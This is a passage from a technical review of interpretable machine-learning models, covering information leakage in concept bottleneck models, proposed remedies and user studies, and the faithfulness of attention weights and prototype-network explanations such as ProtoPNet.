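The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. To find where the model had encoded the missing sign, Mahinpei and colleagues measured how well each concept's score ranked examples with a positive third number above those with a negative one. A score without this information would get 0.5. Both concepts' scores got about 0.75, so each contained some information about the missing concept. Some mixing remained even when all three concepts were included. The three numbers were independent, but each concept's score still ranked examples by each of the other two concepts at 0.6 or better.

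The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In another artificial task, a model could get 74.5% of the answers right from the true concepts and 95.9% from the predicted ones. When the researchers compressed the predicted values into the range from 0 to 1, the accuracy fell to 89.5%. The 95.9% mostly reflects how much information leaked from the image, so it doesn't prove that the concepts were well chosen.

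### Concept predictors that use the wrong part of the image

A concept's predicted value can also be correct on every test image and still depend on the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for individual concepts in the bird models, using images on which the models had predicted those concepts correctly. With all three saliency methods they used, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. They found the problem under independent as well as joint training.

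*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that the bird's eye often counted as relevant regardless of the concept, and that the models predicted features of parts that were not visible. A likely reason is that Koh and colleagues had resolved inconsistent labels by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings, so a network can get "black wings" right by recognising a crow from its head. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warns against concluding from such data that these models cannot learn to use the right evidence, and calls for tests on data with separate concept labels for each image. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves doubt whether existing saliency methods suit concept bottlenecks.

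Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, avoid saliency maps by changing the input and watching the score. They say that a model respects locality if its prediction of a concept depends only on the part of the input that determines the concept. If a picture shows an apple beside a bowl, covering the apple should not change the score for "bowl". They use three tests:

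- One searches for the change outside the relevant region that moves the concept's score the most. This finds the worst case, but the altered image may look like nothing a user would ever submit.
- Another compares real images that share the same true value of the concept and records the largest difference in score.
- The third covers the region of an unrelated concept, and compares the effect with that of covering the right region.

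They found that many concept-based models in use fail to respect locality, even on data with no shortcuts to exploit. The comparison of real images is the hardest to interpret, because two striped birds with scores of 0.95 and 0.75 would count against the model even if it had based both scores only on the stripes.

Raman and colleagues treat locality and leakage as separate problems, and either can occur without the other. The model that separates species by the faintness of their stripes uses the right part of the image but still leaks. If the striped birds in a collection, and only those, were photographed at sea, a model could output "striped" whenever it detected water. Its yes-or-no outputs would match the true concept on those photographs and leak nothing more, but they would be wrong for a striped bird photographed on land.

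Concepts may still give some protection against such shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the concept models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept had appeared against many backgrounds in training. An error rate near one half shows that the backgrounds still caused many mistakes.

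### Measuring what leaks

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest measure of leakage, the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy achievable from the true concepts. For the striped birds, that would be 100% − 50% = 50 points. The measure misses leakage in a model whose other mistakes keep its accuracy below that maximum.

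Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information the predicted concepts add about the answer beyond what the true concepts provide. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. The estimate is how much less uncertain the second classifier's predictions are. On artificial data, the estimates generally fell as the researchers reduced the leakage. Some were negative because of estimation error, though the true quantity cannot be. They had not yet tested the measure on real data.

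By design, this measure is zero whenever the true concepts completely determine the answer, because nothing can add to them. This holds however the model spreads information across its concept scores. In a model with concepts for both stripes and beak, the measure would miss a stripes score that also encodes the beak.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, examine each concept separately. Their score for task leakage is

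max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. For the stripes this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. A similar score covers leakage between concepts. To show why such scores are needed, they trained pairs of models that look equally good by the usual standards. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value and compared the resulting accuracy with that of an answer predictor trained on true concepts from the start.

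| Artificial data | Model | Concepts correct | Answers correct | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Table of numbers | log-odds, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| Simple 2D shapes | log-odds, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Simple 2D shapes | log-odds, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| Simple 3D shapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
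| Simple 3D shapes | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

In the last two rows, both models get every concept and every answer right, yet one of them loses two thirds of its accuracy when it receives the correct concepts in place of its own. Koh and colleagues proposed using concept accuracy to estimate whether a model's concepts match the real ones, although their own experiments suggested that it was not enough. These pairs confirm that concept accuracy can fail completely as a measure of that match.

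Parisini and colleagues' scores for task leakage correlated with this shortfall on all eight of their data sets, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. The correlation was weakest on photographs of skin lesions, one of the two real data sets, where the score would explain only about a quarter of the differences between models. Leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero, and at values of around 10 and above, the models began to learn the answer badly or leak more again. Models that passed on log-odds benefited less from a higher λ than those that passed on probabilities.

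### Concepts from language models

Labelling thousands of images by hand is expensive, so many builders now ask a language model to list concepts for each possible answer. A second system then decides which concepts apply to an image. It may be CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches a picture, or an object detector that finds whatever a phrase describes. The builder gets hundreds of plausibly named concepts without human labels, but no person has checked that each score measures the concept it is named after.

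*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) points out several weaknesses. Some of the listed concepts, such as "spicy" or "loud", are not visual, so their scores have to come from something else in the picture. Some sets of concepts predict too little, and builders make up the loss by adding components that nobody can interpret. Leakage can also enter through the labels. Suppose a language model lists "striped wings" for one species but not for another, and the detector searches each training image only for the concepts listed for its species. The second species then never gets the label "striped wings", even when its wings are striped, so the label partly indicates the species itself.

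Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, argue that information can leak even through a concept layer that nobody has trained. A small calculation shows how. Suppose an image network describes each bird by two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the species depends only on z₁. An untrained layer mixes them at random into two scores, which somebody labels "umbrella" and "Tuesday":

umbrella = z₁ + z₂
Tuesday = z₁ − z₂

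Adding the scores and halving the result gives z₁, which determines the species. The model would be perfectly accurate, but its explanation would be that the bird scored highly on "umbrella" and "Tuesday". In larger networks, a weighted sum of the concept scores can likewise reproduce any weighted sum of the numbers in the image description, provided there are at least as many scores as numbers and the mixture loses no information. With fewer concepts the model recovers less, but Mahinpei and colleagues' random cuts show that it may still recover a good deal.

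High accuracy with several hundred sensible-sounding concepts is therefore weak evidence that the model uses their meanings. A builder can test this by replacing the names with random words, generating new scores and retraining the answer predictor. If the accuracy hardly changes, it did not depend on the original names. Srivastava and colleagues compare models at a small, fixed number of concepts per prediction, such as five, which makes this kind of reconstruction harder.

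### What the user loses

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the model picks up signs of spread and stores them in the number for tumour grade, its recommendations may improve. But a doctor who reads "high grade" next to a recommendation will think the grade explains it. She cannot check the evidence about spread, because the model doesn't display it.

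A user may also draw the wrong conclusion about medicine. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even if a model's predicted probability of "increased tremor" is a strong sign of Parkinson's disease, increased tremor may not be strongly related to the disease in the data. In their example with three hidden numbers, the trained models gave one concept more importance than it had in the rule that generated the answers.

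Correcting a concept can have unpredictable effects because it overwrites everything stored in the number. Suppose a birdwatcher sees a score of 0.75 for stripes on a bird of the faint species, which the model has identified correctly. She can see that the bird is striped, as the score already indicates, so she sets the concept to 1. That is above the line at 0.85, so the model switches to the wrong species. The same problem arises with log-odds. No finite log-odds value represents certainty, so Koh and colleagues replaced a confirmed concept with a value near the top of the range seen in training, which would also fall on the wrong side of the line. In their x-ray experiment, correcting the concepts of a joint model with a λ of only 0.01 slightly increased its error.

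An organisation can test for leakage by correcting concepts on past cases and checking whether accuracy falls. According to Parisini and colleagues, a fall reveals leakage, but a rise does not rule it out. Some newer models represent each concept by a long list of numbers and are trained with corrections, so they can become more accurate when corrected while still storing a great deal of extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having when concepts are missing.

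## Does leakage make a concept bottleneck model less interpretable, and can it be prevented?

Builders can reduce leakage by limiting the information a concept score can carry. But when the named concepts don't determine the answer, a model limited to them makes more mistakes. Most remedies therefore either lower accuracy or give the missing information a separate route to the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage starts from this dilemma.

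### Hard concepts and a side channel

The simplest remedy is to train the answer predictor on true concepts and then give it only a yes or no for each concept. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how such a model handles uncertainty. If the concept predictor gives "stripes" a probability of 0.75, the model works out one answer for a striped bird and one for a plain bird, then averages them with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The answer predictor never receives the 0.75, which affects the result only as the chance that the bird is striped.

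Havasi and colleagues give two reasons why hard concepts make the model less accurate. One is that the concept predictor usually treats each concept separately. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, and each is equally likely. The predictor gives both concepts a probability of 0.5, so half the weight in the average goes to animals that have both or neither. Predicting the concepts in sequence avoids this, because the model can rule out scales once it has predicted fur. However, Kalampalikis and colleagues found that such a model took 3 to 14 times as long to train as an ordinary concept bottleneck model. On the bird photographs, it predicted the concepts better (94% correct against 81%) but identified the species correctly less often (67% against 74%).

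The other reason is an incomplete concept set. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a few extra yes-or-no units without names, whose meaning the model works out for itself during training. They also propose a score for how complete the named concepts are:

I(answer; concepts) / I(answer; concepts and image).

In Mahinpei and colleagues' example with three hidden signs, the image removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. The two named signs settle the answer half the time and otherwise leave it at even odds. They therefore remove half a bit, and the score is 0.5. A builder can tell from a low score that important concepts are missing.

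Users can turn the side channel off, in which case a small network estimates the unnamed units from the named concepts, without using the image. Havasi and colleagues suggest leaving the channel on where accuracy matters most and a partial explanation is enough, and turning it off where a person must know every concept behind the answer. They report that the channel improves accuracy without harming concept predictions or corrections. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), however, argues that a side channel sacrifices both interpretability and the ability to correct concepts.

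### A penalty for extra information

Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous scores but penalise them for containing information beyond the concept. The target score for a yes-or-no concept is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from that target. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score.

The noise matters because small differences between scores can carry information. Suppose the birds with faint stripes score 2 and those with bold stripes score 4. With the noise, the best possible answer predictor could identify the species correctly 84% of the time. If the penalty pulls the scores to 2.95 and 3.05, its accuracy falls to 52%, hardly better than guessing. Without the noise, a sufficiently sensitive answer predictor could still separate the species perfectly using these closer scores.

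To test the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues left some known features out of the concept set. They measured leakage as the share of the uncertainty about these features that the concept scores removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed.

| Data | | No penalty | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial 3D scenes | Leakage | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| | Answers correct | 100% | 100% | 32.2% | 30.1% |
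| Birds | Leakage | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| | Answers correct | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Leakage | 18.5% | 18.0% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| | Answers correct | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 70.5% |

On the artificial scenes, the high penalty removed all the measured leakage. Accuracy fell to about the level of a hard-concept model, so the named concepts had contributed little to the original 100%. The penalty did much less on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the high setting removed less than one point of the 18.5, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage is still difficult when images vary a lot.

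The low penalty on the artificial scenes shows a weakness in the measure. Measured leakage was only 2.5%, yet the model still identified every shape. The measure covered the colours of the floor and walls but not the shape, which the model had to predict. A builder who relied on the 2.5% figure would have thought the leakage problem was nearly solved.

Almudévar and colleagues do not consider the loss of accuracy a flaw, because it means that the predictions depend less on hidden information. When the concepts were informative, correcting them generally helped models with a low or medium penalty the most, and sometimes made ordinary bottleneck models worse.

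### Limiting which concepts affect an answer

Kalampalikis and colleagues ask the builder to draw a graph of permitted connections. In their clothing example, the concept "tops" may affect the answers "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt", but not "ankle boot". The network has only the connections in the graph.

One test of this used a concept set that was too small to tell all the kinds of clothing apart. If the concepts identify an item only as a top, and the three kinds of top are equally common, a model can identify the kind correctly one time in three. Overall, the true concepts allow 60% accuracy.

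| Model | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Black box | 92.7% |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 91.2% |
| Permitted connections only | 57.1% |
| Permitted connections and a side channel | 92.4% |

The ordinary model exceeded the limit by 31 points, while the restricted model stayed below it. As users supplied true concepts, the ordinary model's accuracy fell towards 60%. Training the restricted models took no more than two and a half times as long as ordinary training.

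The graph prevents leakage only through irrelevant concepts. It would not help with the striped birds, because stripes are relevant to both species. A sensible graph would connect the stripe concept to both answers, and the model could still use the difference between 0.75 and 0.95.

Kalampalikis and colleagues switch the side channel off at random during training to discourage the model from depending on it. They estimate how much of the model's predictive power comes from the named concepts and recommend a share above one half. That is a low standard for an explanation, because the channel's unnamed numbers could still contribute almost as much as the concepts. A more useful finding is that the channel hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify, but varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots. A display could use this variation to show readers which answers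 the concepts can explain on their own.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need, so incomplete concept sets are normal. With an incomplete set, a model must get some information from outside the named concepts to be accurate, and he assumes that users will not accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability. He adds that critics are wrong to blame leakage for incomplete explanations, because even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions when its concept set is incomplete.

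He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part that stands for the concept, which a correction changes, and a remainder, which a correction leaves alone. Sufficiency means that the remainders contain all the information about the answer that the true concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

where Y is the answer, R the remainders, C the true concepts and X the image. Localization means that what a concept says about the answer is found in that concept's own part:

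I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where C̄ᵢ is the part that a correction changes, Rᵢ its remainder, and the subscript −i means "all the other concepts".

For example, suppose that stripes and beak shape together identify four equally common species, and only "stripes" is a named concept. Once the true value of "stripes" is known, the image can supply only one more bit about the species, the beak shape, so a remainder that encodes beak shape is sufficient. If the remainder encodes nothing else, the stripes part still supplies its own bit, and localization holds. If the remainder also encodes stripes, the stripes part adds no information. The model could then ignore that part, and a user who corrected it would not change the prediction.

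To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalises the model's error in predicting the answer when all its named concepts are replaced with their true values and the remainders are left unchanged. He proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising this error is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. He has no such proof for localization, but conjectures that networks tend towards simple solutions and that reading a concept from the place where training always puts it is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. As evidence, he trained an ordinary network with no separate reward for predicting concepts, but overwrote 22 of its units with true concept values during training. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the 22 units still partly matched their concepts when no corrections were made.

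His main test used photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. He compared a leaky model, a hybrid with 22 named units and 500 unnamed ones, with an independently trained model, which he treats as leak-free.

| | Leaky hybrid | Leak-free model |
|---|---|---|
| Species correct | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The concept ROC-AUC is the chance that a concept's score is higher for an image that has the concept than for one that lacks it. The two models had almost the same concept ROC-AUC, but the hybrid identified far more species. Corrections also improved the hybrid, and after several of them it was more accurate than the leak-free model with all 22 true concepts.

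Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two models use the concepts by looking at the five largest weights in the sum each model calculates for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of its top five with the leak-free model, nearly as many as two training runs of the leak-free model shared with each other (4.45). A hybrid without the special training shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model, and five units chosen at random from the hybrid's 522 would share about 0.05. He concludes that the two models use concepts in similar ways, and asks why people should call only one of them interpretable.

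### What the bird test leaves out

The largest weights may not show where most of a score comes from. Suppose five named concepts each have a weight of 2 and a value of 1, so they contribute 10 points to a species' score. If the 500 unnamed units each have a weight of 0.05 and a value of 1, they contribute 25. The top five weights would all belong to named concepts, yet most of the score would come from unnamed units. A unit with a small weight can also contribute a lot if its value is large. Estimating how much predictive power comes from the named concepts, as Kalampalikis and colleagues do, would have been a more direct test.

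The unnamed units seem to contribute much of the hybrid's accuracy, since its lead of 25.7 percentage points is about a third of all its correct answers. The special training does seem to make the model use its named concepts sensibly, given the overlap of 4.31 against 2.01, but that doesn't mean those concepts explain most of what the model does.

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that his measures are proxies, which he uses because other researchers do. He argues that by those standards leakage does not make a well-trained model less interpretable. He also says that most claims to the contrary are unfalsifiable, since critics don't define interpretability in this setting. That is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but Lipton's simulatability provides a testable definition, and by that definition the hybrid is less interpretable than the leak-free model. Given the leak-free model's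 22 scores and its weights, a patient reader could work out its answer every time. With the hybrid's 22 named scores, the same reader would have to leave 500 terms out of the sum and could easily arrive at a different species.

His claim that a leak-free model also cannot fully explain its predictions confuses explaining the correct answer with explaining the model's own answer. A leak-free model cannot explain the correct answer, because it lacks some of the relevant facts, but it can still explain how it got from the concepts to its own answer, because it used only those concepts. If Parisini and colleagues' cancer model, which has no concept for spread, is leak-free, a doctor can see that its prediction doesn't account for spread and can allow for that herself. If signs of spread have leaked into the model, she doesn't know whether allowing for them would count them twice. Neither model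 shows how the network got the grade from the image.

Finally, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are still useful, and he sees little reason to prefer a much less accurate model. This is persuasive if readers know that the explanation is partial. But a list of 22 concepts beside a prediction looks complete, and readers can't tell from it that 500 other numbers contributed.

Evidence from another kind of explanation suggests that this danger is real. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports a large study of simulated clinical decisions in which written explanations led people to rely far too heavily on the system's advice. The system was not a concept bottleneck model, so the study shows only that convincing explanations can mislead people in such a setting.

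It is easier to tell users what the concepts leave out when the extra information goes through a separate side channel than when it leaks into the concept scores. Using the switch that Havasi and colleagues describe, a program could make each prediction twice, with the channel on and off. If the two predictions agreed, the display could show that the named concepts were enough, and if they differed, it could show the doctor a warning that the recommendation depends on something outside those concepts. When the extra information is mixed into the score for tumour grade, nobody can switch it off without changing the grade as well.

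### Correcting some concepts but not others

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Espinosa Zarlenga, tests another part of the defence. His special training rewards good answers after all the concepts have been corrected, but a model may have hundreds of concepts, and users will usually correct only a few. The paper calls a set of corrections harmful if it increases the model's average error.

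Correcting a concept can do harm because the answer predictor learns to rely on combinations of named and unnamed information. Suppose a model fails to detect stripes on birds in the shade, and an unnamed unit records the shade. The answer predictor can identify these birds correctly by learning that "no stripes" together with "shade" means the striped species. When a user changes the concept to "stripes", the unit for shade stays the same. The answer predictor then receives a combination that never occurred in training, so its answer is unpredictable.

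Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can increase the average squared error by an arbitrarily large amount even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds. In their construction, if the concept is wrong 1% of the time, the remainder falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 bits. The proof does not establish how common such models are, and it does not cover exact sufficiency.

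Their experiments indicate how often corrections do harm in practice. They drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from the bird data and trained hybrids on each. Fifty concepts allow about 10¹⁵ combinations of corrections, so they sampled 512 random orders in which a user might correct all 50. Without special training, correcting every concept increased the average error. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training, it reduced the average error slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the error still rose above its uncorrected level at least once along the way.

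They then added their own penalty. During training, the program picks some concepts that are already correct and one more to correct, and penalises the model only if the extra correction increases the error. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. The model identified 78.1% of the species, about as many as before.

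These percentages count even a tiny rise in error as harm, so they may overstate the problem for users. The errors are also averaged over many images, so they don't show how often a correction would make the answer wrong for a particular bird. Leak-free models may also have this problem. Verghese and colleagues point out that correcting one concept without correcting related ones can create an unfamiliar combination, even when the concept set is complete. For example, a user might change a bird's wings to black but leave its tail brown.

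The paper supports the defence in one respect, because leaky models trained in this way were accurate and benefited from a complete set of corrections. But it contradicts the suggestion that sufficiency and localization are enough to make leakage harmless. Harm also increased as the concept sets became less complete, and incomplete sets are the ones for which Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage. Like his study, this one had no human participants, and a program supplied the true concepts.

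### What doctors and card players did

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports studies of people using concept bottleneck models for a task. In one, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions. The model gave a second opinion, which was right for seven of the ten. Participants could see its predictions for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and change any of them with a slider. The model then updated its diagnosis.

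The other study recruited 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The model's concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Some participants had an accurate model and others a less accurate one. Within each group, some saw only the suggested move, some also saw the concepts, and some could correct them as well.

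| | Doctors | Blackjack players |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who could correct concepts | 12 | 52 |
| Participants who did | 7 | 23 |
| Corrections | 93 | 243 |
| Corrections that changed the model's answer | 14 | 29 |

Many participants never corrected the model's concepts, although being able to do so is supposed to be the main attraction of these models. Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the doctors' 93 corrections, and 160 of the players' 243, as adjustments by someone who was unsure or wanted to see how the model would respond. They conclude that people had to interact with a model several times to understand how it reached its decisions.

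People who used concept models agreed with them more often than people who used a standard network agreed with theirs, but they did not do significantly better at the task. Furby and colleagues take agreement as a sign of trust, but it is a poor sign of understanding, since a doctor who accepted every suggestion would always agree with the model and be right on seven photographs in ten. Correcting concepts often increased trust, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted. Showing people the concepts without letting them change them had a similar effect on accuracy to letting people correct them.

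These results cast doubt on simulated corrections as evidence of what users will gain. In a simulation, every correction is true and researchers can make as many as they want. But only 12 specialists took part in the skin study, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Neither study compared leaky models with leak-free ones, so neither can show whether hidden information misled anyone.

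Earlier studies that Furby and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, people edited the concepts in a system that recommended documents, and its recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. Those users could presumably judge what they wanted to read better than the system could, whereas a doctor may be no surer than the model whether a photograph shows a plaque. In another, people labelling images with a model's help were right 73.57% of the time when its predictions were fixed and 72.68% when they could direct it to parts of the image. They often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong. People did better at choosing which concepts a model should stop using after the data had changed. Their choices worked better than random ones and almost as well as retraining the model.

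Furby and colleagues also cite a finding that people prefer to see no more than 32 concepts. Keeping to that limit makes leakage harder to avoid, because a shorter list leaves out more information. The 112 concepts in the bird data are enough to identify all 200 species, but when the leak-free model used only 22 of these concepts, it misidentified more than half of the birds.

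## Do attention and prototype networks reveal their own reasons?

Unlike concept bottleneck models, attention networks and prototype networks don't need a list of named concepts. An attention network puts weights on the words of a text, and a prototype network matches parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. Researchers have presented both as inherently interpretable because the weights and matches are part of the model's own calculation.

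In all three designs, an ordinary neural network, the encoder, turns the input into lists of numbers (vectors) that nobody can interpret. A readable layer converts these vectors into concept scores, weighted words or similarities to photographs, and a simple final step computes the answer. A reader can check the final step, perhaps even by hand. But the meaning of the readable layer depends on what the encoder has put into the vectors, which the reader cannot check. The explanation can therefore describe the final step accurately and still be wrong about how the model got from the input to the answer.

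### Attention weights and words

The debate about attention concerned a type of network from the mid-2010s. The encoder goes through a text in order and produces one vector per word, h₁ to h_n. The attention layer gives each vector a weight, and the weights α₁ to α_n add up to 1. The classifier uses only the weighted sum:

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_n h_n

A program can shade each word according to its attention weight, which appears to show which words matter most. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues accept that the weights show how important each vector is, but object to treating them as weights on words. The encoder can mix information from several words, or move it to another position, before the information reaches the attention layer.

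Suppose a review calls a film "not funny either", and each word's vector is a single number, positive for praise and negative for criticism. On its own, "funny" would get +1. But the encoder processes "not" before it reaches "funny", so it gives "funny" −1 instead and carries the −1 forward to "either". Here are two possible sets of weights.

| Word | Encoder's number | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|
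| not | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| funny | −1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| either | −1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weighted sum | | −0.9 | −0.9 |

With the first set of weights, the display highlights "funny" as the reason for a negative verdict, so a reader might suspect a mistake. The verdict depends on "not", which has a weight of only 0.1. With the second set, the display highlights "either", although the sum and the prediction are the same. Both displays correctly show how the sum is weighted, but they are misleading about which words determine the verdict.

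In 2019, several critics, including Jain and Wallace, argued that attention weights are not faithful explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied. According to Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, the papers in this debate measured interpretability in different ways and reached conflicting conclusions. Whether the weights are faithful may also depend on the network. They provide some information about the words if the encoder keeps most of each word's information in that word's vector, but may provide very little if it spreads that information across other vectors. Current language models stack many attention layers, so most of their weights apply to vectors that already combine information from many words.

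### How a prototype network compares photographs

The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019 under the title "This looks like that". The version for birds has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The encoder produces a coarse grid of vectors, one for each region of the photograph.
2. The network measures the distance d between each of these vectors and each prototype, which is a vector of the same length. It converts the distance into a similarity score, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite.
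3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest score in the grid.
4. For each species, it adds up the 2,000 scores with different weights. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the others, and training then adjusts the weights. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

The score rises steeply as the distance shrinks. If ε is 0.0001, a distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, a distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, and a perfect match gives 9.2.

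A prototype starts as a vector, a list of numbers with no corresponding picture. Late in training, the program therefore replaces each prototype with the closest vector from a training photograph of the same species. The display can then box part of the new photograph, show the matching part of the training photograph beside it, and give the score.

A prototype network's comparisons do determine its prediction, as Rudin says, but they are comparisons between vectors, and the reader sees pictures instead. Two vectors may be close for a reason that isn't visible in the pictures, and the box on the photograph may not show the part that produced the vector.

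### Similar to the network, similar to a person

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that a prototype network's display of matching patches is interpretable only if the network's similarity scores agree with people's judgments of which patches are similar. To test this, they tried to make a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's stomach better than its head by changing pixel values by at most 3% of their range, too little for a person to notice. In the examples they print, the network still identified the species correctly.

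They then tested how often such changes could move at least one of the five strongest matches elsewhere, and succeeded with 99.5% of 200 photographs for one network and 93.0% for another. Users are unlikely to meet such carefully designed noise by accident, so these figures show what is possible but don't measure how often displays mislead people in practice.

Their other experiment used a fault that could easily occur in real data if the photographs came from different sources. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files. The three networks they trained were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs with the same species compressed, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the originals. The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the whole loss came from the species that had been compressed. If the networks were about equally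 accurate on both halves in the first test, their accuracy on those species fell to between 10% and 20%.

The displays showed plausible matches between parts of birds, but the scores of those matches dropped sharply when Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression from the images. The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression, which the displays did not show. A box can show where a match is, but not whether the match depends on colour, shape or a compression artefact.

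Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately altered images cut the success rate of the invisible noise to 34% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points. Compressing random training photographs from every species largely removed the dependence on compression and lowered accuracy by at most two points compared with normal training, but a builder has to know about the compression problem before applying this remedy.

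In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) built a bird classifier that was 85% accurate with parts of car photographs as its prototypes. They set out to produce this result, so the model is not typical. But as with the bird concepts "umbrella" and "Tuesday", the predictions depend on the vectors, so a classifier can be accurate even when its pictures make no sense.

### Whether the box shows the right place

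ProtoPNet's standard display relies on each vector in the grid describing the region at the same position in the photograph. But each layer of the encoder combines neighbouring regions, so a vector may depend on the entire photograph. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested the display by deleting the pixels it marked as most important. If those pixels had produced the match, the similarity score should have fallen sharply.

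For ProtoTree, a variant that arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, the score still averaged 95% of its original value over deletions of up to 2% of the photograph. Xu-Darme and colleagues then deleted the pixels marked by PRP, a method that traces the score back through the encoder to individual pixels, and the score fell to an average of 65%. The difference was smaller for ProtoPNet on photographs cropped to the bird (71% against about 60%), probably because even a badly placed box was likely to land on the bird.

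The standard display made ProtoTree look worse than it was. In 51.9% of the model's matches, the marked part of the test photograph barely overlapped the bird, so the model seemed to be matching background. With PRP, the figure was 0.5%. An auditor who relied on the standard display might have rejected the model for recognising birds by their background. The opposite mistake is also possible. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which the imprecise display hid a real dependence on something irrelevant, such as a watermark.

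PRP is a post-hoc method, so users of a model with a built-in explanation needed a separate method to see what the explanation referred to. Even PRP shows only which pixels mattered. Xu-Darme and colleagues mention another technique, which alters the colour, shape or texture of a photograph and records how each score changes, but they add that some similarities remain unintelligible.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the reverse. They left the inside of the box unchanged and searched for changes outside it that would lower the strongest prototype's score. If the box contained everything that affected the score, the score would have stayed the same. In ProtoPNet it fell by an average of 23.7%, and the model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

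They also proposed a repair to the training. The program runs each photograph through the network twice, blacking out everything outside the box the second time, and penalises any difference between the two sets of similarities. It also hides random rectangles in half of the training photographs. The table compares the ordinary version of each network with its best repaired version. TesNet and ProtoPool are other variants of ProtoPNet.

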